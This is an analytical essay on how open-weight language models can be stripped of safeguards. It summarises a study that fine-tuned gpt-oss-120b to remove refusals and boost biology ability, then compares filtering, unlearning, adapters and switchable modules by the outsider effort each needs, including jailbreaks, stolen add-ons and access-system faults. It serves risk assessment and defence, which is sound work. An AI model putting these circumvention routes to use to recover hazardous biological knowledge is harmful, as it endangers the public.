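Academic teams may underestimate a skilled outsider because they lack a large company's training methods. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by using OpenAI's training methods. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

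Removing the refusals was easy. After some extra training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests. Raising its ability in biology was harder. The model improved on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused, but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3.

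OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained gpt-oss didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity either.

This doesn't show that filtering withstands an expert attack, because gpt-oss still had considerable knowledge of virology. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters, which targeted hazardous biosecurity text in particular, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues don't say how much text the filters removed.

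To see whether the cuts had mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two scored about the same on the biology tests. The halving seems to have had little effect, which isn't surprising, since important facts appear in many documents and a model can learn them from the half that remains. We can't tell from this comparison what the hazard filters achieved, because the halving is the only difference the researchers mention.

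They suggest that an outsider might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, because the extra text apparently did so little for o4-mini, but they didn't test this. They trained gpt-oss further mainly by reinforcement learning on biology problems, with a web browser available. The study is therefore better evidence about improving skill than about restoring missing knowledge. It shows how far an expert team could push a 2025 model that already knew a good deal of biology. A more capable open model would start from a higher level.

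The researchers also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one of three other open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its extra training. Filtering one open model achieves little if an equally good unfiltered one is available for download, because an outsider will choose the one that is easiest to misuse. A developer can expect such a model to appear fairly soon. O'Brien and colleagues put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones, and *The Open-Weight Problem*, a more recent explainer for policymakers, puts the gap at roughly three months.

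### The options with open and closed weights

The table shows what an outsider would need to get the restricted knowledge from the public version. For options that involve filtering, we assume the developer has filtered the text carefully.

| Option | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| One unfiltered model with safeguards | Enough training to remove the refusals | A jailbreak that gets past the refusals and classifiers |
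| Post-hoc unlearning | A little retraining | A jailbreak, in some cases |
| Filtered model, with a specialist from a separate run or a full branched copy | A large collection of restricted text, or the specialist's stolen weights | Access to the specialist |
| Filtered model, with a LoRA adapter or separately trained expert | A large collection of restricted text, or the stolen add-on | Access to the add-on |
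| GRAM, module deleted | A large collection of restricted text, or the stolen module | Access to servers that still have the module |
| GRAM, module only switched off | Nothing more, since the download includes the module | A fault or breach in the access system |
| Filtered model with a restricted library | Copies of the relevant papers | Copies of the relevant papers |

Unlearning looks weak in both columns. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people used jailbreaks to extract hazardous information from RMU models without changing any weights.

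The last row applies to every filtered model to some extent, because a user can paste papers into the prompt. Pasted papers can also make up for incomplete retraining, as O'Brien and colleagues found, so an outsider with open weights doesn't have to restore everything the filter removed.

If the developer releases open weights but leaves out the specialist's extra weights, the public gets a model with about the same gaps whether the specialist was made by a separate training run, by branching or with GRAM. The three methods differ in how easily the specialist's own weights could leak and how much damage a leak would do.

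An adapter or a GRAM module for a trillion-parameter model is perhaps 60 gigabytes, far smaller than a full copy. If the developer has published the filtered model and reserved the add-on for vetted users, a thief who steals the add-on can give everyone the specialist, because anyone can download the rest. Updating the public model wouldn't help, since people would still have the old version that fits the stolen add-on. If both parts are closed, a stolen adapter is of little use without the matching base model.

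The same risk applies to the institute that trains a virology expert on its own premises to use with an open model. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed rule against removing such a model's raw weights from a secure environment would be especially important there.

### Deleted or only switched off?

If a developer deletes a GRAM module from the public version, an outsider has to retrain the model on the subject to restore the knowledge. If the developer only switches the module off, the knowledge is still on the server, and restoring it takes no training.

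If one server handles requests from both the public and the laboratory, the access system switches the module on and off many times a day. A wrong default after a software update, or a request assigned to the wrong account, could give a member of the public the full specialist model. That person wouldn't need any skill and might not notice. An intruder who took control of the access system could do the same on purpose, without copying any weights. LoRA adapters have this weakness too if the server keeps them in memory beside the base model. Roland and colleagues tested how well their models resist fine-tuning, but not how often an access system like this would fail in use.

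A switched-off module still protects against jailbreaks better than a refusal does. A prompt can get a model to stop refusing, but it can't turn on a module if the server chooses the modules before the model reads the prompt. The developer then has to secure the logins and permissions that control the module, as with any ordinary software.

Deleting the module from the public servers rules out an error there, but the developer still has to keep the specialist somewhere. If a system mistakenly sent a public request to the laboratory's server, it would expose the same knowledge, and this could happen just as easily with a specialist from a separate training run. With separate servers, the developer can put the specialist on a different network with its own login system, so a single mistake is less likely to expose the knowledge.

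A developer that prefers to share servers can check for such faults. It can log every request that uses a restricted module and compare the log with its list of vetted users. It can also regularly ask the public version questions that the model answers well only with the module on. These checks would help the developer find a wrong setting sooner, but some users might already have received answers.
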